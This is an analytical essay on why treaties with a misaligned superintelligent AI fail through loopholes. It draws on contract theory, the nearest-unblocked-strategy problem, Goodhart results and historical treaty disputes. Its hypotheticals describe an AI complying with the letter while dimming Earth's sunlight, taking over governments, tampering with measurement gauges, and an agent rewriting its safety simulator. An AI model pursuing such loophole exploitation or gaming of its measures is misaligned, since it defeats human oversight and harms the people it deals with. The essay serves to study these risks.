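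Humans could try to infer which clauses matter to the AI by watching which ones it asks for and which it resists. That might work on topics they already have in mind. But the AI would know they were watching, and could argue just as hard over clauses that didn't matter to it.

### Making silence expensive

If a contract doesn't cover something, a court can supply the missing term, called a default. Courts usually choose what most parties would have wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, alongside Spier, as economists of strategic silence. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party would dislike, so that this party has a reason to raise the matter before signing. They called such a term a penalty default.

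One of their examples is the English case of Hadley v Baxendale (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken crankshaft late to the engineers who were to make a new one. The court held that the carrier didn't owe the mill its lost profits, since the carrier had no reason to foresee them. After that decision, anyone who would lose an unusual amount from a delay had a reason to tell the carrier, who could then take more care or charge more.

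The reserve agreement could include a rule that fills each gap against the party that knew of it. If the AI had foreseen the problem with sunlight, it would lose by keeping quiet, but it wouldn't suffer for gaps it had honestly missed. However, somebody would have to prove what the AI knew when it signed. The AI could say that it worked out the effect of the collectors a year later, and if nobody could show otherwise, the rule would have no effect. Suppose the AI would gain 100 from the loophole if nobody proved it had known, nothing if somebody did, and 10 if it raised the matter and bargained honestly. It would then have a reason to speak up only if it thought the chance of proof was above 90 percent.

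But a penalty default doesn't have to depend on what anyone knew. In the carrier's case, a court only has to ask what the mill's owner told the carrier. The humans could similarly insist on the right to decide anything that the AI hadn't raised before signing, which would give them the residual control rights. This seems clearly better than a rule that requires finding out what the AI knew. The AI would bear the risk of events that neither side had foreseen, and would presumably want something in return.

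The AI could respond by attaching ten million true warnings to the agreement, burying the important one among them, and later pointing out that it had disclosed the problem.

A worse problem is that defaults only fill gaps. The AI would deny that the agreement has a gap about sunlight, since it grants the AI all energy beyond Earth. Before a default could apply, someone would have to decide that these words don't settle the question. The old rule of reading unclear terms against their drafter wouldn't help if the humans had drafted them.

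Rewarding disclosure also raises a problem of proof. Francetich and Schipper describe a 2020 model by Herweg and Schmidt in which a neutral arbitrator gets a seller to reveal design flaws without anyone having to describe them in advance. The method works only if someone can verify the flaws afterwards, and Francetich and Schipper cite evidence that in real procurement the parties often disagree even then.

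### Paying for results when the possible actions are unknown

People could look for a contract that works even if they don't find out what the AI knows. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who hires an agent and knows only some of the actions the agent can take. Each action has a cost to the agent and produces output that may depend partly on luck. The principal sees the output but not the action, and can't require the agent to pay anything. Because the principal has no idea how likely the unknown actions are, they judge each contract by the worst average result those actions could produce.

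Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best *linear* one, which pays the agent a fixed share of the output. Suppose a known action yields 100 and costs the agent 25. With a half share, the agent can earn 50 from it and keep 25 after costs. The agent may know many other actions, but will choose one of them only if it also leaves at least 25. Such an action must yield at least 50, because the agent gets only half, so the principal gets at least 25 too.

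More generally, if the known action yields $y$ and costs $c$, an agent's share of $\alpha$ guarantees the principal

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha y - c),$$

as long as the agent can make a profit from that action. The best share is $\sqrt{c/y}$, which here is exactly one half. A share of 0.4 would guarantee 22.5, and a share of 0.6 about 23.3.

Other contracts are easier to game. Suppose the principal pays a bonus of 50 if output reaches 80, and nothing otherwise. The known action still leaves the agent with 25. But the agent may have a free method that produces exactly 80 slightly more than half the time, and nothing the rest of the time. The agent would prefer this method, and the principal would get only about 15 on average.

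Carroll shows that the principal can't improve its guarantee by offering several contracts and letting the agent's choice reveal what it can do. Kambhampati (2022) proves in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that choosing a contract at random can improve the guarantee, if the principal regards a random draw as protection against the unknown.

Carroll's theorem is the most encouraging result here for the less aware party, because its guarantee holds even if the principal can't foresee everything the agent might do. But the principal must know at least one useful thing the agent can do and how much effort it takes, and people might struggle to estimate that effort for a superintelligence.

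The agent also mustn't gain too much from bad actions themselves, apart from the pay. Carroll's formula shows how quickly such gains eat into the guarantee in the example above:

| Most the agent could gain from an action, apart from pay | Best share for the agent | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 39 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 75 or more | none works | 0 |

Carroll says the model doesn't suit cases where the agent might be able to steal all the output. A misaligned superintelligence that could take the Sun's energy would be such a case, unless people could make the theft unprofitable in some other way.

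Finally, the principal must measure the output it values, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the measurement. If the agent could produce nothing and make the gauge show 100, the principal would pay 50 and get nothing.

Even with an accurate gauge, the humans would still have to decide what it should measure. They could replace the AI's right to all energy beyond Earth with a right to an amount proportional to Earth's harvests. Dimming the Sun would then reduce the AI's energy allowance, even if the AI did it in a way nobody had foreseen. But the AI could still take over Earth's governments while the harvests grew. To prevent that, the humans would need to measure self-government as well. If they did this by checking that officials counted every vote honestly, an honestly counted vote to hand over the planet would still get a perfect score.

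## Why banning one harmful plan leads to a similar one

The humans could wait for the AI to exploit a loophole and then ban what it did. If it dims the Sun, for example, they could add a clause forbidding that. Each new clause would stop the plan it describes, since the AI follows the agreement's exact wording. But the AI chose that plan because it served the AI's aims, and a slightly different plan would probably serve them nearly as well.

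Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the replacement the *nearest unblocked strategy*, meaning the unbanned plan most similar to the banned one. The entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, illustrates this with a story about programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tidies files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a large penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it starts planning research into a new one. They find a way to penalize forcing any mind-altering drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to give the drugs, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily.

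After the programmers penalize persuasion too, the AI goes back to harmless chores, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit without its cooperation, and it finds a way to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

The argument has three preconditions. First, the AI must be searching for plans that lead to some outcome, so that it keeps searching when one plan is blocked. Second, there must be too many possible plans for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, you could forbid a player the centre square and check that none of the other eight has the same effect, but nobody can check every alternative to heroin. Third, the AI must lack an exact statement of what people value. Chess has too many positions to list, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because checkmate has an exact definition.

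Such a statement would be harder to write than it looks. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated. Similarly, the instruction "Make people happy, but not in a horrible way" would have to be much longer for a reader who didn't already know what counts as horrible.

### What each ban gains

Let $X$ be the set of plans the AI could carry out, $u(x)$ the value of plan $x$ to the AI, and $B_1, \dots, B_n$ the sets of plans that the bans describe. An AI that keeps to the letter chooses

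$$x_n = \arg\max_{x \,\in\, X \setminus (B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_n)} u(x),$$

which is the plan it likes best among those that no ban describes. The value of the plan to humans appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose the AI in the reserve agreement has four options, with these invented payoffs:

| Plan | Value to the AI | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept all of Earth's sunlight | 100 | 0 |
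| Intercept all but a token band | 98 | 1 |
| Intercept all but a slightly wider band | 96 | 2 |
| Leave Earth's sunlight alone | 60 | 100 |

If humans ban intercepting all the sunlight, the AI switches to the token band. The AI loses 2 and humans gain 1. If they also ban the token band, the AI switches to the wider band, with the same loss and gain. The AI leaves the sunlight alone only after a third ban, on the wider band, which gains humans 98.

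Real collectors could leave a band of any width. Suppose there are twenty harmful widths, each worth 2 less to the AI and 1 more to humans than the one before. The first nineteen bans would gain humans 19 in total, and the twentieth would gain them 81. People who gave up after ten bans would have gained only 10 of the possible 100.

Bans are enough once they cover every harmful plan that the AI prefers to its best harmless one. Humans don't need to ban a harmful plan worth 50 to the AI, because it would prefer the harmless plan, which is worth 60. They can also reduce the number of bans they need by making the harmless plan more attractive. If they paid the AI 37 for leaving the sunlight alone, the harmless plan would be worth 97, and two bans would be enough even with twenty widths. But they would then have to define "leaving the sunlight alone" well enough to know when to pay.

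A competent drafter would ban every width at once with a clause such as "The AI shall not reduce the sunlight that reaches Earth." The AI could comply and still aim mirrors at Earth, make it unbearably hot, and charge people for shade. If an amendment fixed the total amount of light per year, the AI could deliver too much of it in summer and too little in winter. Each amendment covers more than the last, but it restricts only the variables its drafters thought of.

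Amendments can also create loopholes. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a naval wargame tournament with fleets designed using a program called Eurisko. The rules let damaged ships trade places with fuel tenders in the rear, so the program produced a plan to use warships as tenders. The organisers made the swap slower from 1982. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Lenat as reporting that the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new design had a damaged ship sink itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

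### What happens to anything left out

The payoff table assumes that the AI's favourite plans are bad for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this must be true under certain conditions.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes the world by $L$ attributes, each of which people always want more of. A robot maximizes a measure that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so the robot can't increase everything forever. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because if one were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little and spend the freed resources on something it measures.

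One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers measure only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can't go below zero, the system will end up with about 7.1 of each measured attribute and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.

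The main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. Let $U(s)$ be people's utility in state $s$, and let $C(s) \le 0$ describe the states that resources allow. $U$ and $C$ are continuous, and both increase with every attribute. The crucial condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any utility level, however terrible, maximizing any fixed measure that omits an attribute eventually pushes people down to that level or below it, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

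In the reserve agreement, the AI maximizes its own aims instead of a measure that humans gave it, but much of the reasoning still applies. A clause that protects the soil prevents the AI from using the soil, but doesn't reduce its reason to use anything the agreement leaves out. Such omissions matter only for things that compete with the AI's aims. The agreement needn't protect folk songs, because the AI presumably gains nothing if people forget them, but the AI may gain a lot if people lose control of their governments.

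Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid this harm. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, maximizing the measure no longer does harm, but it is hard to tell a robot to preserve things nobody has listed. Humans can also revise the measure at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world little between revisions, and doesn't hinder them. If the robot can waste resources without limit, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

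### How much detail a safe objective needs

The theorem does not rule out adding the missing attributes, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a safe list would have to be impractically long. They imagine a software agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The agent raises the limits to reduce outages and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could patch the reward against either trick once they knew of it, but there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

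In their simplest model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let $q$ be the proportion of outcomes that are safe, $p$ the chance that the AI could bring about any particular outcome if it tried, and $v$ the chance of a safe result that people insist on. If $v$ is greater than $q$, the objective must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right)$$

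bits of information about what people want. The factor $1/p$ arises because pointing to one safe outcome isn't enough. It may turn out to be impossible, so the objective also needs a second choice, a third choice, and so on, until it reaches one that is possible.

Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, and people want at least an even chance of safety. The minimum length is then about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly a hundred thousand pages of plain text. That is far too long for a treaty but not for a computer file. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger, because they think specifying even one outcome for a software agent might take terabytes.

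The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is false of human values, since someone who hates one famine will hate the next. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement probably stays very large even then. But a modern AI also learns a great deal about human values from human writing before anyone gives it an objective. This knowledge helps less in a treaty. The AI may understand that people want a normal winter, but it will lose nothing by denying them one unless the treaty's enforceable terms forbid it.

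The danger also depends on how hard the AI searches. In Marklund and colleagues' model, random behaviour is safe because an agent needs skill to do much damage. If people limit the agent's capabilities by the right amount, even a crude objective can leave them better off than having no AI. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and two co-authors, proves a related result. When an AI departs from its existing behaviour, the true improvement is at least the measured improvement minus a penalty for the departure. An AI that maximizes this lower bound can't do worse than before, though it may not be able to do better either.

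A hard search doesn't always end badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the principle that a measure stops being good when people start aiming at it. In its basic model, the measure equals the true goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the measure becomes less informative among the highest-scoring options, but only very slowly. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually go with worse results. By the paper's rule of thumb for such cases, being more selective than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99.

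It would therefore help to know which kind of error an agreement has. Loopholes are probably more like the second kind, since a few plans satisfy the terms perfectly and still defeat the whole purpose. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, so they want to limit how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Developers could apply such a limit to an AI they control, but the signers of the reserve agreement can't choose how hard the AI looks for loopholes.

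### When the preconditions fail

Some agreements cover so few possible actions that drafters can list them all. A treaty that divides up radio frequencies leaves fewer options open than a treaty about the future of a planet, so a few well-drafted bans might be enough for it.

The AI might also not be the sort of mind that searches for ways around a ban. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, distinguishes motives about outcomes from motives about actions. Someone who wants fewer lies in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, while someone who refuses to lie rejects a statement simply because it would be a lie. An AI that refused in this way to cheat on agreements would have no reason to look for a clever reading of "energy beyond Earth".

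An AI can have both scruples and long-term goals. A house seller who refuses to lie but badly wants to sell can still avoid mentioning the damp. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI's scruples rule out one strategy, its long-term goals might lead it to look for the most similar one they allow. He thinks this matters most when the AI has so many easy routes to power that it can avoid every one it objects to and still succeed, and he suggests that people restrict the routes as well as shape the AI's motives. That may be feasible for AIs somewhat more capable than people, but a superintelligence would have a great many routes to restrict.

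Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, raised a different objection in a comment on the Arbital entry. He wrote that nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes something while avoiding a list of bad solutions, because the idea "looks totally doomed". He argued that if people can't define what they want, they should build a system that doesn't maximize anything they have defined. Yudkowsky guessed that they really disagreed about whether advanced AIs would end up maximizing something over a wide range of options. One alternative is an AI that takes the actions a human would approve of, but Yudkowsky thought this kind would probably become a maximizer eventually too.

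Christiano's objection seems right as advice to engineers, but it doesn't solve the problem with the reserve agreement, because the humans who sign it didn't choose how the AI works. If the AI maximizes its own aims, a list of prohibitions turns it into the system that Christiano thought nobody would build. His objection is a reason not to rely on such lists and to look at alternatives, such as listing what the AI may do.

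Another response is to have the AI work out what the bans have in common, as AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds a ban each time. Armstrong would have the robot treat the bans as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. With more varied examples, such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings", it might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether any set of examples would be rich enough for this, and whether the robot might learn to manipulate its owner instead.

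Commenters on the post pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. This helps with vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of vase colours, but it does harm when the simplest rule is wrong. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" is simpler than any rule about what they value. A later comment, apparently by Armstrong, says the author no longer really agrees with the post.

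Whatever its merits for training, the proposal addresses a problem that the reserve agreement doesn't have. After two amendments about sunlight, a superintelligence would know what the humans were worried about, perhaps better than they did. But it would have no reason to act on that knowledge unless whoever enforced the agreement also treated the bans as examples of the harm to avoid.

### Why a treaty is harder to amend than a machine

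For most of the Arbital story, the programmers can add a penalty whenever they like. But amending a treaty with an AI would normally require the AI's consent, and the AI would want something in return for giving up a loophole that benefits it.

Suppose both columns of the payoff table are in the same currency and the humans can pay the AI to accept a ban. The ban on intercepting all the sunlight costs the AI 2 but is worth only 1 to the humans, so no price would benefit both. The same is true of the ban on the token band. But all three bans together cost the AI 40 and are worth 100 to the humans, so any price between 40 and 100 would benefit both. Parties who negotiate over one loophole at a time could therefore fail to agree on the first amendment, even though both would benefit from a full settlement.

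The humans can propose the full settlement only if they know which plans it must cover. They would also be buying back something they thought they already had. If the two sides split the gain equally, the humans would pay 70 for sunlight that is worth 100 to them, which leaves them with 30.

The original agreement could let humans add bans without the AI's consent. The AI would have good reason to refuse such an agreement, since people could then ban everything it wanted to do. Any limit on this power would be another term with its own loopholes.

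In another respect, a treaty partner may be easier to deal with than the AI in the story, which cares only about happiness. A treaty partner might want to keep the peace, either because conflict would use up resources or because it values good relations for their own sake. Carlsmith lists four things that determine whether an AI will grab power: how satisfied it is with its best peaceful option, how averse it is to the available ways of taking power, how much it fears a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power. Generous terms could make the AI more satisfied with its peaceful option, and a useful agreement could give it more to lose if an attempt failed.

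The risk of ending the peace can matter more than any ban. If exploiting a loophole has a probability $r$ of ending a peace that the AI values at $P$, then intercepting all the sunlight is worth $100 - rP$ to the AI. It will leave the sunlight alone if $rP$ is greater than 40, even if no clause mentions sunlight. With a 10 percent risk, the peace would have to be worth more than 400.

The gap of 40 is invented, and Earth's sliver of sunlight is worth far less than that to an AI that has all the rest. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares asking for that sliver to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for 77 dollars out of a fortune of 170 billion. Arnault doesn't hand out money just because the amount is small, and an AI that cared nothing for people likewise wouldn't spare them the light. But the AI would give up so little by sparing it that even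 a mild preference for peace would be enough reason to do so. If the AI could trade the light for control of Earth's governments, it would have much more to gain, and a mild preference might not be enough.

An AI that wants peace would also search for loopholes that don't threaten peace. It might dim the light so gradually that no generation thought the change was worth fighting over. Peace also doesn't require human self-government. If people came to depend on the AI so completely that they never opposed it, there would be peace, but they would have lost self-government, which was half the purpose of the agreement.

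## Past treaties evaded within their wording, and the rules for reading unclear terms

If humans tried to amend a treaty with a superintelligent AI, the AI could demand a concession for every loophole it gave up. The humans would concede less if they could show that the existing terms already forbade what the AI was doing. Nations have argued about treaties in this way for centuries, and courts and diplomats have worked out rules for settling such arguments. The rules are easier to judge after seeing how past treaties went wrong.

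### The Walking Purchase

In the 1730s, the sons of William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania, were in debt and wanted to sell land that belonged to the Lenape, whom the colonists called the Delaware. The Penns produced what they claimed was a 1686 treaty giving them a tract extending "as far as a man can goe a day and a half" (Huntington Library, *Walking Purchase Collection*). The document was an unsigned draft, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Walking Purchase*. The sale had never gone through, because William Penn hadn't sent enough goods to pay for the land.

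The Lenape leaders wanted to know how much land this meant. An agent of the colony showed them a misleading map, which made the tract seem to stop at a nearby creek, and they agreed. The Delaware Tribe of Indians' *The Walking Purchase* adds that they expected a leisurely walk down a path along the Delaware River. But the colonists had already scouted and cleared a route, and they hired three fast runners. Two dropped out, and the third covered 55 miles by the tribe's account and more than 60 by the encyclopedia's. The surveyors then slanted the far boundary to the northeast, which doubled the area. The Penns ended up with about 1,200 square miles.

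Most of this was plain fraud, since the deed was worthless and the map was misleading. But the running was literal compliance, because even if the deed had been genuine, a man running along a cleared path would still have gone as far as he could in a day and a half. The fraud got the Lenape to agree, and the running then greatly increased the amount of land the agreement covered.

When the Lenape protested, Pennsylvania got the more powerful Iroquois to rebuke them. Most of the Lenape moved west, and many later sided with the French against the British in the Seven Years' War. In 2004, the Delaware Nation sued for 314 acres of the land. The courts dismissed the case, ruling that they couldn't decide it even if all the fraud allegations were true, as Wikipedia's *Walking Purchase* reports.

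The clause was easy to exploit because the size of the tract depended on the buyers' own actions. The reserve agreement has a similar weakness. It bars the AI from Earth's atmosphere, but the thin upper atmosphere swells and shrinks with the amount of ultraviolet light it gets from the Sun. The AI could block some of that light to shrink the zone it had promised not to enter, then move its machines closer.

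### "Heavy" missiles in SALT I

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *SALT I Interim Agreement* and promised to build no more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. Article II also forbade them to convert launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans wanted to stop the Soviets from putting bigger missiles into their existing silos, but the agreement doesn't define "heavy". The Soviets wouldn't agree on a definition, so on the last day of the talks the American delegation announced that the United States would count a missile as heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest light missile then in service. The Soviets made clear that they didn't accept this definition.

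The two sides did agree that the silos themselves shouldn't grow by more than 10 to 15 percent. A silo that grows by 15 percent in both depth and diameter, however, gains 52 percent in volume. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, said that the limit allowed such an increase in only one dimension, but the text doesn't specify this.

By early 1975, the Soviets were replacing their SS-11 missiles, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with SS-19s of about 100. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives these figures in its critique *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). The new missile was about 45 percent larger, yet American intelligence found no silos enlarged beyond the limit. The Heritage Foundation concluded that the Soviets had violated the "American-defined" spirit of the agreement but not its letter. A State Department report, included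 in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), also concluded that the missile's size was not a violation.

This was literal compliance, at least if the American purpose counts as the purpose of the agreement. But the Soviets had openly refused the definition, and the Americans knew exactly where the gap was when they signed, whereas the humans in the reserve agreement didn't know theirs existed.

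The humans could still copy the American delegation and attach a statement of how they understood the terms. For example, they could say that "energy beyond Earth" doesn't include sunlight on its way to Earth. The statement would have no legal force if the AI rejected it, but the humans would at least learn before signing that the AI wanted the sunlight. This would only help with interpretations the humans had thought of in advance.

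The missile dispute ended without a judge. The Americans raised it in a private commission of diplomats from both countries, and the two sides then defined "heavy" by weight in their next treaty, SALT II, which the United States never ratified. The Soviets, in turn, objected to shelters that the Americans put over their own silos during construction. The Americans said the shelters only kept out the weather, but they cut their size by almost half and later stopped using them. Each side wanted further agreements from the other, so it was worth giving way on small things.

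### The ABM Treaty and weapons nobody had invented

On the same day in 1972, the two countries signed a treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles, known as anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. The drafters knew they couldn't foresee every weapon, so they added a statement about weapons that didn't exist yet. Thirteen years later, a dispute about what the treaty allowed centred on this statement.

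Article V of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) forbids each side from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Statement D of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) provides that the parties would discuss specific limits on any future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers.

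In 1983, President Reagan announced a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, and many of the ideas involved weapons in space. In October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts, and banned only their deployment. This became known as the broad interpretation. Under the narrow interpretation, which the government had presented to Congress until then, Article V covered all ABM systems, whatever their technology.

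Government lawyers had several arguments for the broad reading. Article II describes the technology of 1972 (*Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, Los Angeles Times, 1986), so newer technology might fall outside it. If Article II did cover future weapons, Statement D would be superfluous (*ABM Treaty Interpretation*, 1987). During the negotiations, the Soviets had also resisted American attempts to ban exotic weapons.

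Supporters of the narrow reading could reply that "currently" implies the list might change. Statement D would also still have a use, since it lets the parties agree on limits for a new kind of weapon at a permitted site on land. And testing lasers in space would defeat the point of a treaty meant to prevent nationwide defences. Joe Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, a Senate aide, opposed the broad reading. In *The Treaty Power*, they recount that the State Department's legal adviser first claimed that testimony to the Senate in 1972 supported the broad reading, and later blamed the mistake on young lawyers on the staff.

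The ABM Treaty's meaning was disputed on this point. Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I and now advised Reagan, wrote to McFarlane the next day that the legal point was ambiguous. His memo, published by the State Department as *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, also gives a practical reason for caution. The United States was accusing the Soviets of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, an accusation that relied on the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The Soviets defended the radar by reading a single exception in isolation. If the Americans read the treaty that way too, they would weaken their own case.

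Reagan soon compromised with a presidential directive, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), which calls the broad reading "fully justified" but keeps the programme within the narrow one. Congress later blocked tests that only the broad reading would allow. Malamud's *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (1993) reports that the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading that year. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

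A superintelligence would have less reason to hold back. It has no Congress to cut off its funds. It might also expect to need generous readings from humans much less often than humans would need them from it, so it would lose little by insisting on the literal wording.

### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

In 1840, Captain William Hobson, acting for Britain, signed a treaty with Māori chiefs in New Zealand. More than 500 Māori had signed it by the end of the year, but only 39 chiefs signed a sheet in English. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* compares the two texts. (The Tribunal is the body that New Zealand set up in 1975 to investigate Māori claims under the treaty.)

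| Subject | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Government | The chiefs cede sovereignty | The chiefs grant *kawanatanga*, or governance |
| Land and other property | Māori keep undisturbed possession | The tribes keep *rangatiratanga*, the authority they had always had |
| Land sales | Only the Crown may buy land from Māori | The chiefs agree to sell land to the Queen at agreed prices |

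No Māori word meant quite the same as "sovereignty". The chiefs knew *kawanatanga* from the New Testament, where it described the position of people like Pontius Pilate, and they knew of the governor of New South Wales. They could reasonably think they were accepting a governor for the British settlers while continuing to rule their own people.

In 2014, the Tribunal concluded that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up their sovereignty. *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti* (Williams, 2014) reports its finding that Britain meant to acquire the power to make laws for everyone, but that Hobson didn't explain this to the chiefs. The historian Ned Fletcher disputes that the texts conflict. He argues that the people who drafted the English text also wanted Māori self-government to continue, and used "sovereignty" for a power compatible with it. The E-Tangata article *There's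 no clash between Te Tiriti and the Treaty* describes the book in which he makes this case.

The treaty is mainly a case of disputed meaning, although the Māori claimants argued that the British had deliberately misled the chiefs. If Fletcher is right, the wording did less damage than later governments did by giving "sovereignty" a stronger meaning than the treaty's drafters had intended. The reserve agreement could be damaged in the same way if, over a few centuries, an AI that took part in most discussions of it gradually changed what people took its words to mean.

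The English text ends with the chiefs accepting the treaty's "full spirit and meaning". This didn't help, because the two sides had different ideas of what that spirit was.

### The Vienna Convention

Countries now mostly follow the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires them to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any related agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Readers should also consider the parties' later conduct if it shows that they agree on a meaning. A word has a special meaning if the parties intended it to.

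Article 32 allows the reader to look at drafts and records of the negotiations to confirm the meaning found under Article 31, or to find a meaning when Article 31 leaves the text unclear or leads to an absurd result. Under Article 33, when a treaty is written in several languages, each version normally has equal authority. If the versions still differ in meaning after the reader applies the other rules, the reader should choose the meaning that best reconciles them, considering the treaty's purpose.

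These rules support the State Department's view of the SS-19. The ordinary meaning of "heavy" doesn't specify a volume, and the American statement wasn't part of the context, because the Soviets had rejected it. The rules are less decisive about the ABM Treaty. Its purpose favours the narrow reading, but the records of the negotiations give some support to the broad one.

The convention covers treaties between states, so the parties to the reserve agreement would have to adopt its rules explicitly. Even then, the AI would have a good argument that sunlight still in space is, in ordinary language, energy beyond Earth. The humans would reply that the agreement was meant to leave them a habitable planet. But the agreement never states its purpose, so the AI could say the agreement was meant only to divide the solar system by location.

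A preamble stating that the agreement's aim was to keep Earth habitable and under human government would help, because a reader could then reasonably take "all energy beyond Earth" to mean all the energy that Earth doesn't need. The AI would reply that a purpose only helps to choose between meanings the words can have, and that "all" has only one. Lawyers disagree about how far a stated purpose can change the way a text is read, so the humans might win, but they couldn't count on it.

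The preamble would do little to protect the billion people living as software in orbit, because its aim is to protect Earth and they live elsewhere. The preamble also would not settle the case in which people vote to hand over the planet, since the AI could describe that vote as an act of human government.

The rule about later conduct could help the AI. If it dimmed the light too gradually for anyone to complain, it could argue a century later that people had accepted its reading by staying silent. The humans would have to object to every tiny reduction or include a term under which silence never counts as agreement.

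### Reading against the drafter

Courts in many countries interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. For example, if an insurance policy covers "storm damage" without making clear whether that includes floods, these courts read the term in the customer's favor. The insurer could have written a clearer policy and shouldn't profit from having failed to. The rule has less influence on treaties, because countries usually negotiate the wording together. But the Waitangi Tribunal similarly held that Britain, which drafted and explained the Treaty of Waitangi, had to make its intentions absolutely clear.

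This rule would work against humans if they drafted the reserve agreement, so they might ask the AI to write it in order to get the benefit of any doubt. But the AI could write terms that left no doubt, such as "all energy beyond Earth, including sunlight at any point before it enters the atmosphere", and rely on the humans to miss what this implied. The rule applies only to unclear terms, so it wouldn't protect the humans from precise ones, which a superintelligence could use to do more harm.

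The parties could agree to interpret unclear terms against the AI regardless of who wrote them. Interpretation would then depend on which party was better able to foresee problems. American courts use a similar idea in a different setting.

### How the weaker party understood the words

When a treaty between the United States and a Native American nation is unclear, American courts read it as that nation would have understood it. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a Chippewa chief owned outright the land that an 1863 treaty set aside for him, so that an heir could lease it without the government's permission. The Court pointed out that the United States had written the treaty in its own language, with skilled diplomats and its own interpreter. It therefore read the words as the Chippewa would naturally have understood them, rather than in the technical sense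 lawyers might give them, and held that the chief owned the land outright.

Treaties from the 1850s gave tribes in what is now Washington State the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" other citizens. The state later argued that this only gave tribal members the same chance to fish as everyone else. By then, commercial fleets could take most of the salmon before the fish reached the tribes' waters. In 1979, the Supreme Court decided that the tribes had a right to a share of the fish, up to half of the harvest if they needed that much for a moderate living. It added that the side with better negotiating skills and command of the language had a responsibility not to take advantage of the other.

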